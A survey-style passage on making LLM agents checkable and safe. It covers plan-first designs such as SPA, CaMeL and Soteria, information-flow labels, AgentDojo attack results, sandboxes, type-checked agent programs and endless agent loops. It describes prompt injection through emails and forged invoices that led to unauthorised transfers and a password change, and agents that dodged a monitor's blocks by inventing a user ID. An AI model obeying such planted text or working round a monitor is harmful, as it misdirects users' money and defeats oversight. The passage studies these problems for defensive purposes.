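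They work in a loop instead. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) divides each round into seven phases. The model reads everything so far and writes what it wants to do next. The software around the model extracts an action from this text, finds the matching tool, runs it and turns the result into text. It then saves a summary and either stops or adds the result to what the model reads in the next round.

An agent that plans as it goes hasn't chosen its third action when it runs its first tool, so a checker can examine each proposed action but can't tell whether a harmful one will follow. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) found that most deployed agents plan this way, but methods for checking workflows in advance need a finite workflow that somebody has already specified. Developers can restrict which tools an agent may call, use a grammar to force each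 call into a valid format, or undo some actions afterwards, but none of these gives a checker the whole plan.

The loop also exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. The model receives its instructions and tool results as the same kind of text, so an email containing "forward all invoices to this address" may change what the agent does next.

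### A complete plan before the first action

Some designers have the model write its whole plan in a small language before any tool runs. A checker accepts or rejects the plan, and a fixed interpreter runs accepted plans exactly as written. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a recent system of this kind.

SPA's planning model receives the user's request, a list of tools and short descriptions of results stored from earlier requests. It never receives the contents of a file, message or web page, so text hidden in them cannot change the plan. The model gets one attempt per request. If the checker rejects the plan, SPA reports a failure, because a model that kept revising an unsafe plan in response to error messages might eventually get it accepted.

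A plan is a list of steps, and the language has six kinds:

| Step | What it does |
|---|---|
| retrieve | loads a result stored during an earlier request |
| tool | calls one tool; no other step can affect the outside world |
| q-llm | gives data to a second language model, which has no tools and must answer in a declared format |
| display | shows something to the user |
| condition | runs one of two branches |
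| loop | runs its body once for each item in a collection |

The values in a step can only be constants, earlier results, parts of earlier results, and lists or records made from these. The language has no arithmetic, text templates or user-defined functions. Each condition applies one of eight simple tests, such as whether two values are equal, and combining tests requires nesting conditions. The checker can therefore determine from the plan's text which earlier results each step depends on.

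These restrictions rule out some ordinary calculations. A plan cannot add two invoice amounts, and a loop cannot keep a running total, because variables created in its body disappear at the end of each iteration. The plan has to pass the numbers to a tool or to the second language model, which may add them incorrectly.

### Labels for secrecy and trust

The checker gives every value an information-flow label with two parts, how secret the value is and how far its source can be trusted. When a value depends on several others, it gets the highest secrecy and the lowest trust among them:

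label(a, b) = (max(secrecy(a), secrecy(b)), min(trust(a), trust(b)))

SPA allows more elaborate scales, but two levels of each are enough here: public or private, and trusted or untrusted.

For a tool call, the checker combines the labels of all the arguments with the labels of any decisions that led to the call. It admits the call only if both of these hold:

- The combined secrecy is no higher than the tool may receive.
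- The combined trust is no lower than the tool requires.

The tool's result gets this combined label, adjusted by a label the system's administrator set for the tool's output. So a web search can return untrusted data even when the search terms came from the user. The second language model cannot improve a label, so its summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted.

The checker must track a plan's conditions as well as its arguments, because an attacker can influence a condition even when no argument is suspicious. Suppose a plan pays the landlord if an email says the rent is overdue. The account and the amount may come from the user, but whoever writes the email decides whether the payment happens. The checker therefore adds the condition's label to every step in both branches.

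This is abstract interpretation, with labels instead of the ranges that the eBPF verifier tracks. The checker needs only a single pass over the plan, even if the plan has loops, because no variable carries over from one iteration to the next and so every iteration starts with the same labels.

### Paying the account named in an invoice

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice from a supplier called Acme. The planning model writes:

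```
1: invoice = read_file("acme-invoice.txt")
2: details = q-llm("find the account and amount", invoice)
3: send_money(details.account, details.amount)
```

The administrator has labelled the output of `read_file` as private, and as untrusted because outsiders write some of the files. The `send_money` tool may receive private data but requires trusted input.

| Step | Label of the input | Label of the result |
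|---|---|---|
| 1 | public, trusted (the file name comes from the request) | private, untrusted |
| 2 | private, untrusted | private, untrusted |
| 3 | private, untrusted | none, because the checker rejects the call |

SPA rejects the whole plan before the file is opened. An attacker could have replaced Acme's account number in the file with their own, without adding any hidden instruction. Fixing the plan in advance does not prevent this attack, because the plan does exactly what the user asked and the second model would correctly extract the false number.

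If the user includes the account number in the request, the checker still rejects the plan, because the amount comes from the invoice and the checker rejects any plan with an untrusted argument. The plan passes if the user supplies both the account number and the amount.

The invoice also keeps its label when the agent saves it for later. In an example by Girrens and Wang, the user has the agent save the invoice on Monday and asks it on Tuesday to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". The planning model sees only a description of the saved invoice. When the plan retrieves the invoice itself, the label is still attached, so the payment fails the same test.

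The rule even forbids a sensible precaution. Suppose the user keeps a trusted list of suppliers' accounts and pays Acme a fixed monthly fee. A plan could look up Acme's account in the list and pay the fee only if the invoice names the same account. The account and the amount would then both be trusted, and a forged invoice could at most trigger or prevent the usual payment to Acme. But because the comparison uses the invoice, the checker treats everything in both branches as untrusted and rejects the payment.

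### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, chat, travel and banking systems. One task, quoted in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), asks the agent to pay the bill in a named file. Girrens and Wang ran each task without an attack, then did 949 more runs with hostile instructions planted in the tools' results. GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, wrote the plans.

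| | Flow checks off | Flow checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without an attack | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 54.7% | 29.5% |
| Successful attacks | 0.4% | 0% |
| Runs in which the plan was executed | about 81% | about 37% |

These averages give more weight to the groups of tasks with more attack runs. If every task counts equally, the number of tasks completed without an attack fell from 51 to 27. The figures for tasks under attack are harder to interpret, because *Indirect Prompt Injections* shows that planted text sometimes overwrites information the agent needs.

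Even with the flow checks off, only four attacks succeeded. All four exploited the same banking task, in which planted text reached the second language model and the model's output went into sensitive tools. Three caused unauthorised transfers and one changed the user's password. Turning the flow checks on stopped all four, but most of the protection evidently came from planning before reading. Girrens and Wang did not test an ordinary looping agent, so their figures don't show how many attacks would have succeeded against one.

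The drop in the share of tasks completed ranged from 35 percentage points in travel to about 6 in banking, or one task out of 16. AgentDojo's scoring may partly explain the small drop in banking, because five of the banking tasks count as completed even if the agent does nothing.

SPA can also hide the real tools' descriptions from the planning model, in case a malicious tool's description contains instructions. The model then plans with tools it invents, and SPA tries to match them to real ones. This matching failed in about three quarters of runs, and task completion when there was no attack fell to 14.1%, or 6.7% with flow checks.

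### False rejections and real risks

Girrens and Wang attribute the lost tasks mainly to the trust rule. With flow checks on, about 53% of runs ended in a rejection, typically because the plan passed a tool's untrusted output to a tool that requires trusted input. Many legitimate tasks, such as paying a bill, require exactly that, and they consider the loss inherent in strict enforcement. A better planning model might complete more tasks, but it could not pay an account named in an invoice without breaking the rule.

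The eBPF program with the 800-byte buffer is a clear case of false rejection, since it stays within the buffer for every possible input. But a checker that must allow for every invoice is right to reject the invoice plan, because the plan pays the right account if the invoice is genuine and a thief if it is forged.

The supplier-list plan is much closer to a false rejection, because a forged invoice could not redirect the money. Other false rejections come from labels that are too broad. For example, if everything `read_file` returns is labelled untrusted, that includes files the user wrote. Girrens and Wang do not report how many rejected plans fell into each group, so it is unclear how much of the drop from 53.0% to 29.0% came from blocking real risks and how much from unnecessary refusals.

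The four successful attacks are also a poor measure of the risk, because the attack consists of planted instructions, which plan-first systems resist well. An attacker who quietly changed an account number instead might succeed far more often with the flow checks off.

Girrens and Wang suggest three ways to recover some of the lost tasks. The checker could label each field of a value separately. A tool could set a different requirement for each argument, so that a payment needs a trusted account but accepts an amount from an invoice. SPA could also add endorsement, a step it currently lacks, which raises a value's trust level after an explicit check. Endorsement would let the supplier-list plan through, but whoever decided which checks count would then be part of the trusted base.

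### CaMeL and checks during execution

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, also has one model write a plan and a second model, without tools, read untrusted text. The plan is written in restricted Python, without features such as arbitrary `while` loops (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). CaMeL's interpreter tags each value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a short policy function that checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call. One policy blocks a password change unless the new password came from a trusted source.

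Checking during execution lets CaMeL use facts that do not exist when the model writes the plan. A calendar entry may be trustworthy if the user wrote it and untrustworthy if somebody else did. CaMeL can check who wrote the entry, while a checker that runs before execution has to treat it as untrustworthy. However, CaMeL may discover a violation only after earlier steps have sent messages or changed files.

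CaMeL's protection also depends on each tool's policy being correct, whereas SPA applies one rule to every tool. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) formalizes this kind of tagging. It defines a small language with information-flow labels for agents, models CaMeL in it, and proves a noninterference theorem, which limits how data with one label can affect results with another.

Tags must also stay attached to data when one agent passes it to another. An agent may copy text from a tool, including an attacker's words, into the instructions it writes for a second agent, which would then read those words as a command. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL's interpreter so that agents pass such text as a separate, tagged value.

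Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT, which extends CaMeL by checking the plan before it runs. CaMeLoT turns the plan into a finite diagram of states and checks it with a model checker, which explores every path through the diagram. It treats a loop as something that may repeat any number of times, which keeps the diagram finite but can cause false rejections. CaMeLoT could fully express 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies written for AgentDojo. The other six depended at least partly on facts known only at run time.

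CaMeLoT and CaMeL usually agreed on AgentDojo's 97 tasks without attacks. Both completed 42 and blocked 17, and in another 22 both let the plan run but it failed to do the task. CaMeLoT alone completed 9 and CaMeL alone completed 7. These disagreements came mostly from CaMeL blocking plans because of run-time facts, such as who could read a file. SPA is therefore not the only system that makes false or overcautious refusals, although its 53% isn't directly comparable because the systems used different models and policies.

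A check of the whole plan can also require that something happen later. CaMeL checks its policies against one call at a time, so they cannot easily require an agent that opens a security incident to resolve it eventually. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for a security team, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers expected this result because they had chosen rules that CaMeL is not designed to express.

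When CaMeLoT rejects a plan, it sends the planning model a description of the offending path and prompts it to repair the plan. SPA does not allow this. No tool has run at that point, so the description cannot contain text planted in a tool's result. Retries are harmless if the rules are complete, but if the rules have a gap, each retry is another chance for an unsafe plan to pass.

### Giving a blocked agent somewhere to go

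Blocking individual actions in an ordinary agent loop can leave few useful results. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a refusal, the agents tried other routes, such as inventing a user ID. Dantas and colleagues call this loss the "verifier tax" and caution that the finding rests on one study.

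When an SPA plan is rejected, the agent cannot look for another route, but the user gets no result. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) aims to offer the agent a safe alternative. Its planning model writes a set of states connected by tool calls, with conditions that decide which call comes next. Dafny, a program verifier, checks that every call meets the tool's requirements, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path obeys the organisation's rules.

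In one example, a plan looks up an airline reservation, calculates how many hours ago it was booked, and cancels it if the result is 24 or less. The rules also require the agent to confirm that the passenger has not yet taken any of the flights. The plan omits this check, so Dafny rejects it and the model tries again, up to eight times.

Unlike SPA and CaMeL, Soteria has a language model carry out the finished plan, and the model may depart from it. A monitor therefore checks each call again. If it blocks one, the model can consult the plan for the permitted next steps. He and colleagues added these parts one at a time in a test on 50 airline tasks:

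| Share of runs that broke no rule | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked plan | 74% | 54% |
| Plan checked by Dafny | 80% | 56% |
| Also with ready-made, checked sub-plans | 80% | 58% |
| Also with the monitor | 100% | 100% |

Checking the plan did little to prevent violations when the model could still ignore the plan. A fixed interpreter avoids that problem. The perfect scores are also less impressive than they look, because the monitor enforces the same rules that the test uses to count violations. If a rule is missing from both, the test will not detect violations of it. He and colleagues fixed some incorrect rules and added missing ones while reviewing their results.

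Soteria's gain in completed tasks is stronger evidence. With Claude Opus 4.6, it completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best other method. Its rules describe particular procedures, so they can let an agent act on outside data that SPA's general trust rule would exclude. But the advance check assumes that each tool behaves as described. If a tool's result contradicts its description, the monitor stops the run, but only after the tool has acted.

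### Limits on rounds and cost

Every SPA plan finishes if all its tool and model calls finish, because its loops only go through finite collections. However, the lengths of those collections are not known when the plan is checked. If a hostile website returned a list of a million items, a plan could make a million further searches, provided the search tool accepts untrusted input.

Liu's λ_A, a small formal language, addresses this kind of problem for the ordinary agent loop by giving the loop a countdown, like the `k` in the total-language version of division. With a limit of n, the loop runs for at most n rounds, whether or not the model stops it. The theorem assumes that every model and tool call ends, so a tool that never returns could still hang the agent in its first round.

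The proof also assumes that the loop's body calls itself at most once per round. This is true of an ordinary agent loop, but the language's grammar permits a body that calls itself twice. The number of rounds then roughly doubles each time n increases by one, as with the doubled functions in Simplicity and Clarity, and a limit of 20 allows 1,048,575 rounds.

A second theorem limits the total cost to n times the cost of the most expensive call. Liu's example has 20 rounds and model calls at one cent each, for a maximum of 20 cents. The proof counts one call per round, but a normal round has a model call and a tool call, so the maximum doubles to 40 cents if the tool also costs a cent. Liu's own table of measurements counts both calls, and it includes a research agent with a limit of 20 rounds that made 15 of a possible 40 calls.

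Someone also has to know the cost of the most expensive call in advance. Each round adds a tool's result to the text the model reads, so later calls tend to cost more, and the ceiling is of little use without a limit on the length of that text.

Even a simple limit on rounds would improve some existing agents. Liu examined 835 agent configuration files from GitHub and found 88 with no sign of a stopping rule. But a limit on rounds doesn't restrict what the agent does in each one, and an agent can send money to a thief in a single round.

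*FAOPs* (Shanghooshabad, 2026) presents Functional Agent Operating Procedures, a language for the written procedures of organisations such as banks, for example issuing a monthly account statement. Most of these procedures are finite, specified workflows, the kind that Dantas and colleagues consider suitable for checking in advance. SPA and CaMeL instead have a model write a new plan for each request. A FAOPs procedure can combine actions, branches, loops and calls to other procedures, but, as in Clarity, it may not call itself, directly or through other procedures.

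An optional extension requires every loop to have a maximum number of rounds and every action to have time and cost limits, so even a question to a person needs a deadline. The compiler combines the limits for sequences and branches much as Simplicity's checker combines its time bounds. For loops, it multiplies the limits for the body by the maximum number of rounds. For steps that run in parallel, it uses the longest time limit and adds the cost limits.

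Suppose a procedure reads a ledger, which takes at most 5 seconds and one cent. It then has a model draft a statement up to three times, at no more than 30 seconds and 5 cents per draft, with a free check of 2 seconds after each. Leaving aside small overheads, the limits are

time: 5 + 3 × (30 + 2) = 101 seconds

cost: 1 + 3 × 5 = 16 cents.

Shanghooshabad proves that every run either finishes or reports failure within such limits. The proof assumes that the executor, the program that runs the procedure, can enforce the limit on each call, with help from the outside service where necessary. It does not assume that a model or tool will answer. Its assumption is more realistic than λ_A's, but a timeout on the bank's own computer may not meet it. Shanghooshabad warns that a remote operation can keep running and costing money after the executor stops waiting. A payment could therefore go through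 after the executor has reported that it failed. The language does not yet have all-or-nothing transactions, which Shanghooshabad plans to add.

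## Agents that write ordinary code

An SPA plan cannot add two invoice amounts, which a model can do in one line of Python. Agent developers increasingly want that freedom, so many agents now write programs in general-purpose languages. Such programs are much harder to check in advance.

### Code in place of fixed-format calls

In the usual agent loop, the model writes one tool call at a time in a fixed format, normally JSON. If it writes a program instead, the program can call several tools, pass results from one to another, and return only the answer.

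Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of finding who in a team of 20 has overspent a travel budget. With separate tool calls, the model requests each person's expenses, reads more than 2,000 lines and adds them up itself. With code, a script fetches and adds up the expenses, and the model reads only the names of the two or three people who overspent. On complex research tasks, code cut Anthropic's average use from 43,588 to 27,297 tokens (the pieces of text that providers count and charge for). Accuracy rose less, for example from 25.6% to 28.5% in a test of finding internal information. Anthropic sees little benefit for single calls, or for tasks where the model should reason about every intermediate result.

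The idea gained wide attention with CodeAct, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) presented in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*. They tested 17 models on 82 tasks that usually needed several tools, and code gave the highest success rate for 12 of the models. A version of GPT-4 solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, in an average of 5.5 turns, and 52.4% with JSON, in an average of 7.6. The strongest open model did slightly better with JSON, solving 15.9% of the tasks compared with 13.4% with code.

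Those models are now obsolete, but newer experiments suggest the same conclusion. *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) tested three open models on 119 tasks in a simulated company, with hypotheses fixed beforehand. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (Si, Bi and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-6 Astra control simulated robots in 700 tasks.

| Study and model | Success with fixed-format calls | Success with code | Tokens per task |
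|---|---|---|---|
| Rai, Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 26,602 → 4,362 |
| Rai, Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 16,779 → 5,112 |
| Rai, Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 74,608 → 7,553 |
| Si and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra | 63.1% | 71.7% | 788,000 → 276,000 |

The robot study counts only input tokens, and only on tasks that both agents solved. Gemma's higher success rate could be due to chance. Part of Rai's saving came from the way the agents found tools. The code-writing agent searched for the tools it needed, while the other agent read descriptions of all of them. When a small model first picked a few tools for each agent, Qwen still used 62% fewer tokens with code.

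Some comparisons favour code less clearly. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 of 14 models did at least as well with code. The other three, all older, often wrote a backslash and the letter n where their scripts needed a real line break, and GPT-4o's score fell from 81.9% to 55.0%. The tools returned no real results, so the test shows whether models request the right calls but not whether their programs can handle unexpected results.

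In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026), two coding agents had to do everything through one tool that runs code. The share of tasks they solved changed by less than three percentage points. Compared with the cheapest alternative, the restriction cut costs by 24.6% for one combination of agent and task and raised them by 14.4% for another, though the increase was not statistically significant. These agents could already run shell commands, so they probably had less to gain from the restriction.

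Rai also found that a model writing a program needs information that an agent in a loop does not need, because the model must write code to handle a tool's result before seeing one. Rai's tool descriptions therefore stated what each result would contain. Without those statements, success with code fell from 89.1% to 66.4% for Gemma and from 55.5% to 16.0% for Nemotron, well below their rates with fixed-format calls. Qwen's success rate fell by less than two points.

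### Familiar languages and small ones

Wang and colleagues argued that models write code well because their training data contains a lot of it. If so, a new plan language should start at a disadvantage. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) gave four models the same problems in different languages. The models solved about 59–89% in common languages such as Python and 27–84% in less common ones such as Lua and Haskell, but at most 1% in languages absent from their training data.

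*DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 18 specialised languages, including Solidity and Lean. On average, 31.37% of the programs passed the language's syntax check and 11.64% did the task. The choice of language explained 77% of the variation in task success, and the choice of model explained 8%. But the tasks differed too, from drawing charts to proving theorems, so much of that variation may come from the difficulty of the tasks rather than the languages. The test also left out the strongest closed models.

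The opposite argument is that a small language leaves fewer ways to go wrong. *Anka* (Al Mazrouei, 2025) describes a language for processing tables that has one way to write each operation and requires a name for every intermediate result. Claude 3.5 Haiku had not been trained on the language and learned it from a guide of about 100 lines. On tasks with three to five steps, the model succeeded 100% of the time with Anka and 60% with Python, where it often lost earlier data by reusing a variable name.

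That category had only ten tasks, so the gap is four tasks. On the ten tasks labelled "hard", Python scored 100% and Anka 90%. Anka's overall lead, 95.8% to 91.2%, matches an average over 80 of the 100 tasks, which excludes the 20 that Al Mazrouei wrote to provoke common errors.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. A full description of Anka fits in a prompt, but no short guide can convey the years of conventions and libraries behind Verilog or Lean. A model can therefore find a small language easy to write without having trained on it, at least for simple tasks. None of these studies compared a current leading model's performance on the same agent tasks in a checkable plan language and in Python, which would settle the question.

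A designer can also restrict a language that models can already write, as CaMeL does with Python. But familiar syntax may not be enough. Starovoitov saw models give up on eBPF programs even though they can write C. A small language also isn't necessarily checkable. Anka, for example, has a `WHILE` loop, so a checker can't assume that its programs stop.

### Restricted interpreters and sandboxes

An interpreter for restricted Python runs each step of a program itself and supports only the features its designers chose. It can therefore record where every value came from and apply a rule to each tool call, as CaMeL's interpreter does. But the program can't use most of the packages that attract people to Python.

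A sandbox runs ordinary programs, including their packages, while the operating system or a virtual machine confines them. It can limit which files and network addresses a program reaches and how much time and memory it uses, but it does not track values inside the program. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) gives the example of a rule that data from customer A must never go to customer B. If a program may read A's records and send messages to B, a sandbox cannot enforce that rule.

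| | Restricted interpreter | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Programs it runs | those that use the supported features | any program for that system |
| What it can guarantee | every tool call obeys a rule about its arguments and their sources | the program stays within set files, network addresses and resource limits |
| What it leaves open | actions that the rules wrongly allow | misuse of anything the program may reach |
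| Trusted base | the interpreter, the rules and the tools | the operating system or virtual machine, and its settings |

*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) warns that running generated programs makes new kinds of attack possible, and an error in either the interpreter or the sandbox could let a program escape it. The two work well together because the sandbox can contain a program that gets past the interpreter.

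The word "sandbox" can refer to very different levels of protection. Rai's sandbox was an ordinary process with resource limits, which is enough for simulated tools but would not protect the files on a real machine. Anthropic runs scripts in a separate environment and pauses them at each tool call, which it passes to the developer's software. That software can inspect the call and refuse it, but like a monitor on an ordinary agent loop, it receives no information about which calls will follow.

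### Checking shell commands

Many coding agents act by writing shell commands, the typed instructions that start programs and manage files. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a checker on 9,930 commands for 482 tools. Of these, 1,986 were valid commands from a collection written by people. Althoubi made the rest invalid by changing each in one of four ways, such as adding an option the tool does not have.

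The checker uses the shell to check the syntax, looks for the named program on the machine, and compares the options with the program's help text. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. The syntax and program checks alone caught half of the invalid commands with no false rejections. All 198 false rejections came from options that the checker did not find in the help text. When it skipped one ambiguous kind of option, false rejections fell to 7.0% and it still caught 95.8% of the invalid commands.

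Four fifths of the test commands were invalid, which makes the checker look more reliable than it would be with an agent that makes few mistakes. If an agent got only 50 commands in 1,000 wrong, then at the rates measured in the test, the checker would catch about 48 of them but also reject 95 of the 950 valid ones, so two out of three rejections would be mistaken. Althoubi suggests blocking a command only when it fails one of the two exact checks, and treating doubts about options as warnings.

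The study tests whether a command is valid, not whether it is safe. A command that deletes the user's home directory can have correct syntax, name a real program and use documented options. Althoubi says that the checker does not assess intent and that its design assumes an agent that makes mistakes but isn't trying to cause harm.

Althoubi also tested 640 edits to Python files and found that the edit format determined which errors a checker could catch. An edit that identifies lines by number, such as "replace lines 40 to 52", changes the wrong lines without any error if the file has since gained a line. Such a shift in line numbers silently corrupted 99.1% of files. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace failed visibly when the text no longer matched, and they never changed the wrong place as long as the software rejected ambiguous matches.

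### Checking the type of every program

Language-Based Agent Control checks the meaning of a generated program more closely. Zhou and colleagues built a version called ELBA in Haskell, where a function's type shows whether it can affect anything outside the program. If an agent must produce a program of type `Int`, a whole number, the program can calculate but cannot access a file or the network.

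Useful agents need some effects, and a developer permits these through a small library. In one example, an agent compiles bibliographies and may only write entries that come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The library has functions to search DBLP, fetch an entry and add an entry to a file. The agent's program can get a value of type `Trusted Bib` only by fetching an entry, and the function that adds entries to the file accepts only that type. All three functions have the effect type `BibIO`. Haskell's general function for writing files has a different effect type, so a program that uses it fails the check.

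Each time the application calls the agent:

1. ELBA sends the model the request, the available functions and the required type.
2. The model writes a complete Haskell program.
3. The type checker accepts it or returns an error, and the model may try again.
4. ELBA runs the accepted program.

A program can also call another agent and give it what it has just read. The new agent's program must satisfy the same type or a stricter one. ELBA therefore lets an agent choose later actions in response to data, which SPA and CaMeL do not.

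By the main theorem, if a type guarantees some property of the tool calls made by every ordinary program of that type, it guarantees the same property for programs that contain agent calls. The proof replaces each agent call with an ordinary function that requests a program from the model, checks its type, and runs it or reports failure. The model's program may contain agent calls too, but they have a smaller depth limit than the call that produced them, and a call with a limit of zero always reports failure. After enough replacements, only an ordinary program remains, and the original guarantee applies to it.

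The proof lets the model write anything at all, including whatever an attacker wants. It does depend on other conditions:

- The language's own guarantee has to hold. Haskell contains functions that bypass its types, so generated programs must stay within Safe Haskell, a subset without them.
- The developer has to write the surrounding application in the same language, because a separate script could ignore the types.
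- The library has to express the right rule. If its fetch function marked an unchecked web page as `Trusted Bib`, false entries would pass.

The depth limit does not guarantee that the agent stops. Haskell allows unrestricted recursion, so a program could call agents in an endless loop or run forever without calling any. Even if every program finishes, with a limit of 3 and ten agent calls per program, the application queries the model 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 times. Zhou and colleagues suggest that richer type systems could add guarantees about termination and resource use.

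In a test with 100 bibliographies, none of ELBA's 925 citations were false, while 19 of the 1,002 citations from an ordinary agent with web search were. The type ensures that the entries come from DBLP, but not that they suit the topic.

ELBA enforces rules about secrecy and trust with an existing Haskell library that, like CaMeL, checks labels as the program runs. Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on the 21 chat tasks in AgentDojo, using four models. With rules on, ELBA completed 8 to 10 tasks and CaMeL 4 to 6. With rules off, ELBA completed 14 to 18 and CaMeL 13 to 17. The two systems enforced different rules, so the gap doesn't come from the type system alone. ELBA also took about three times as long as CaMeL.

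These models ignored all of AgentDojo's attacks even without rules, so Zhou and colleagues simulated the worst case by making any agent that read an attacker's instructions obey them. Between 16% and 42% of the attacks then succeeded without rules, depending on the model, and none succeeded with rules. However, the rules also lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 67–76% to 40–48%.

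These models had little trouble with Haskell, a much less common language than Python. They had to retry after a type error an average of 0.13 times per run, and only 7 of 2,688 runs failed because the model never produced a well-typed program.

### Agents that never stop

The agent's own program is not the only code that can run forever. Developers write the surrounding loop, usually in Python with a framework, a ready-made set of components for building agents. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched 6,549 public agent projects for loops that could repeat model or tool calls without limit. Their tool, IAL-Scan, reads a project's code without running it:

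1. It translates code for eight frameworks into a common description of model calls, tool calls, stored data and limits.
2. It links these into a graph, including connections that the framework makes and that do not look like loops in the source code.
3. It finds cycles that repeat expensive calls or keep adding to stored data.
4. It discards a cycle if it finds a firm limit that covers it.

IAL-Scan found 340 candidate endless loops, which a language model narrowed to 74. Two researchers then read the code and confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects, about 0.7% of the projects searched. IAL-Scan has no soundness guarantee, and alerts from other methods revealed seven loops it had missed, so the true number is higher. Liu found no stopping rule in a much larger share of agent configuration files, but a framework may apply a limit that isn't in the file.

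Most of the frameworks offer such limits, for example on the number of turns. In the confirmed cases, no firm limit covered the cycle that repeated. Some developers had set no limit. A limit can also apply to the wrong loop. For example, an agent may be limited to ten turns per run, while a second loop restarts it until an evaluator approves the answer. Each run ends within ten turns, but the restarts can continue forever.

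Whether other loops ended depended on the model's output. In a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, the code calls the model in a loop and exits once it gets text or a tool request. If the reply is empty, the code adds a message requesting real output and tries again, with no limit on attempts. If the model kept returning empty replies, the assistant would keep running, and the model's input would grow with each attempt.
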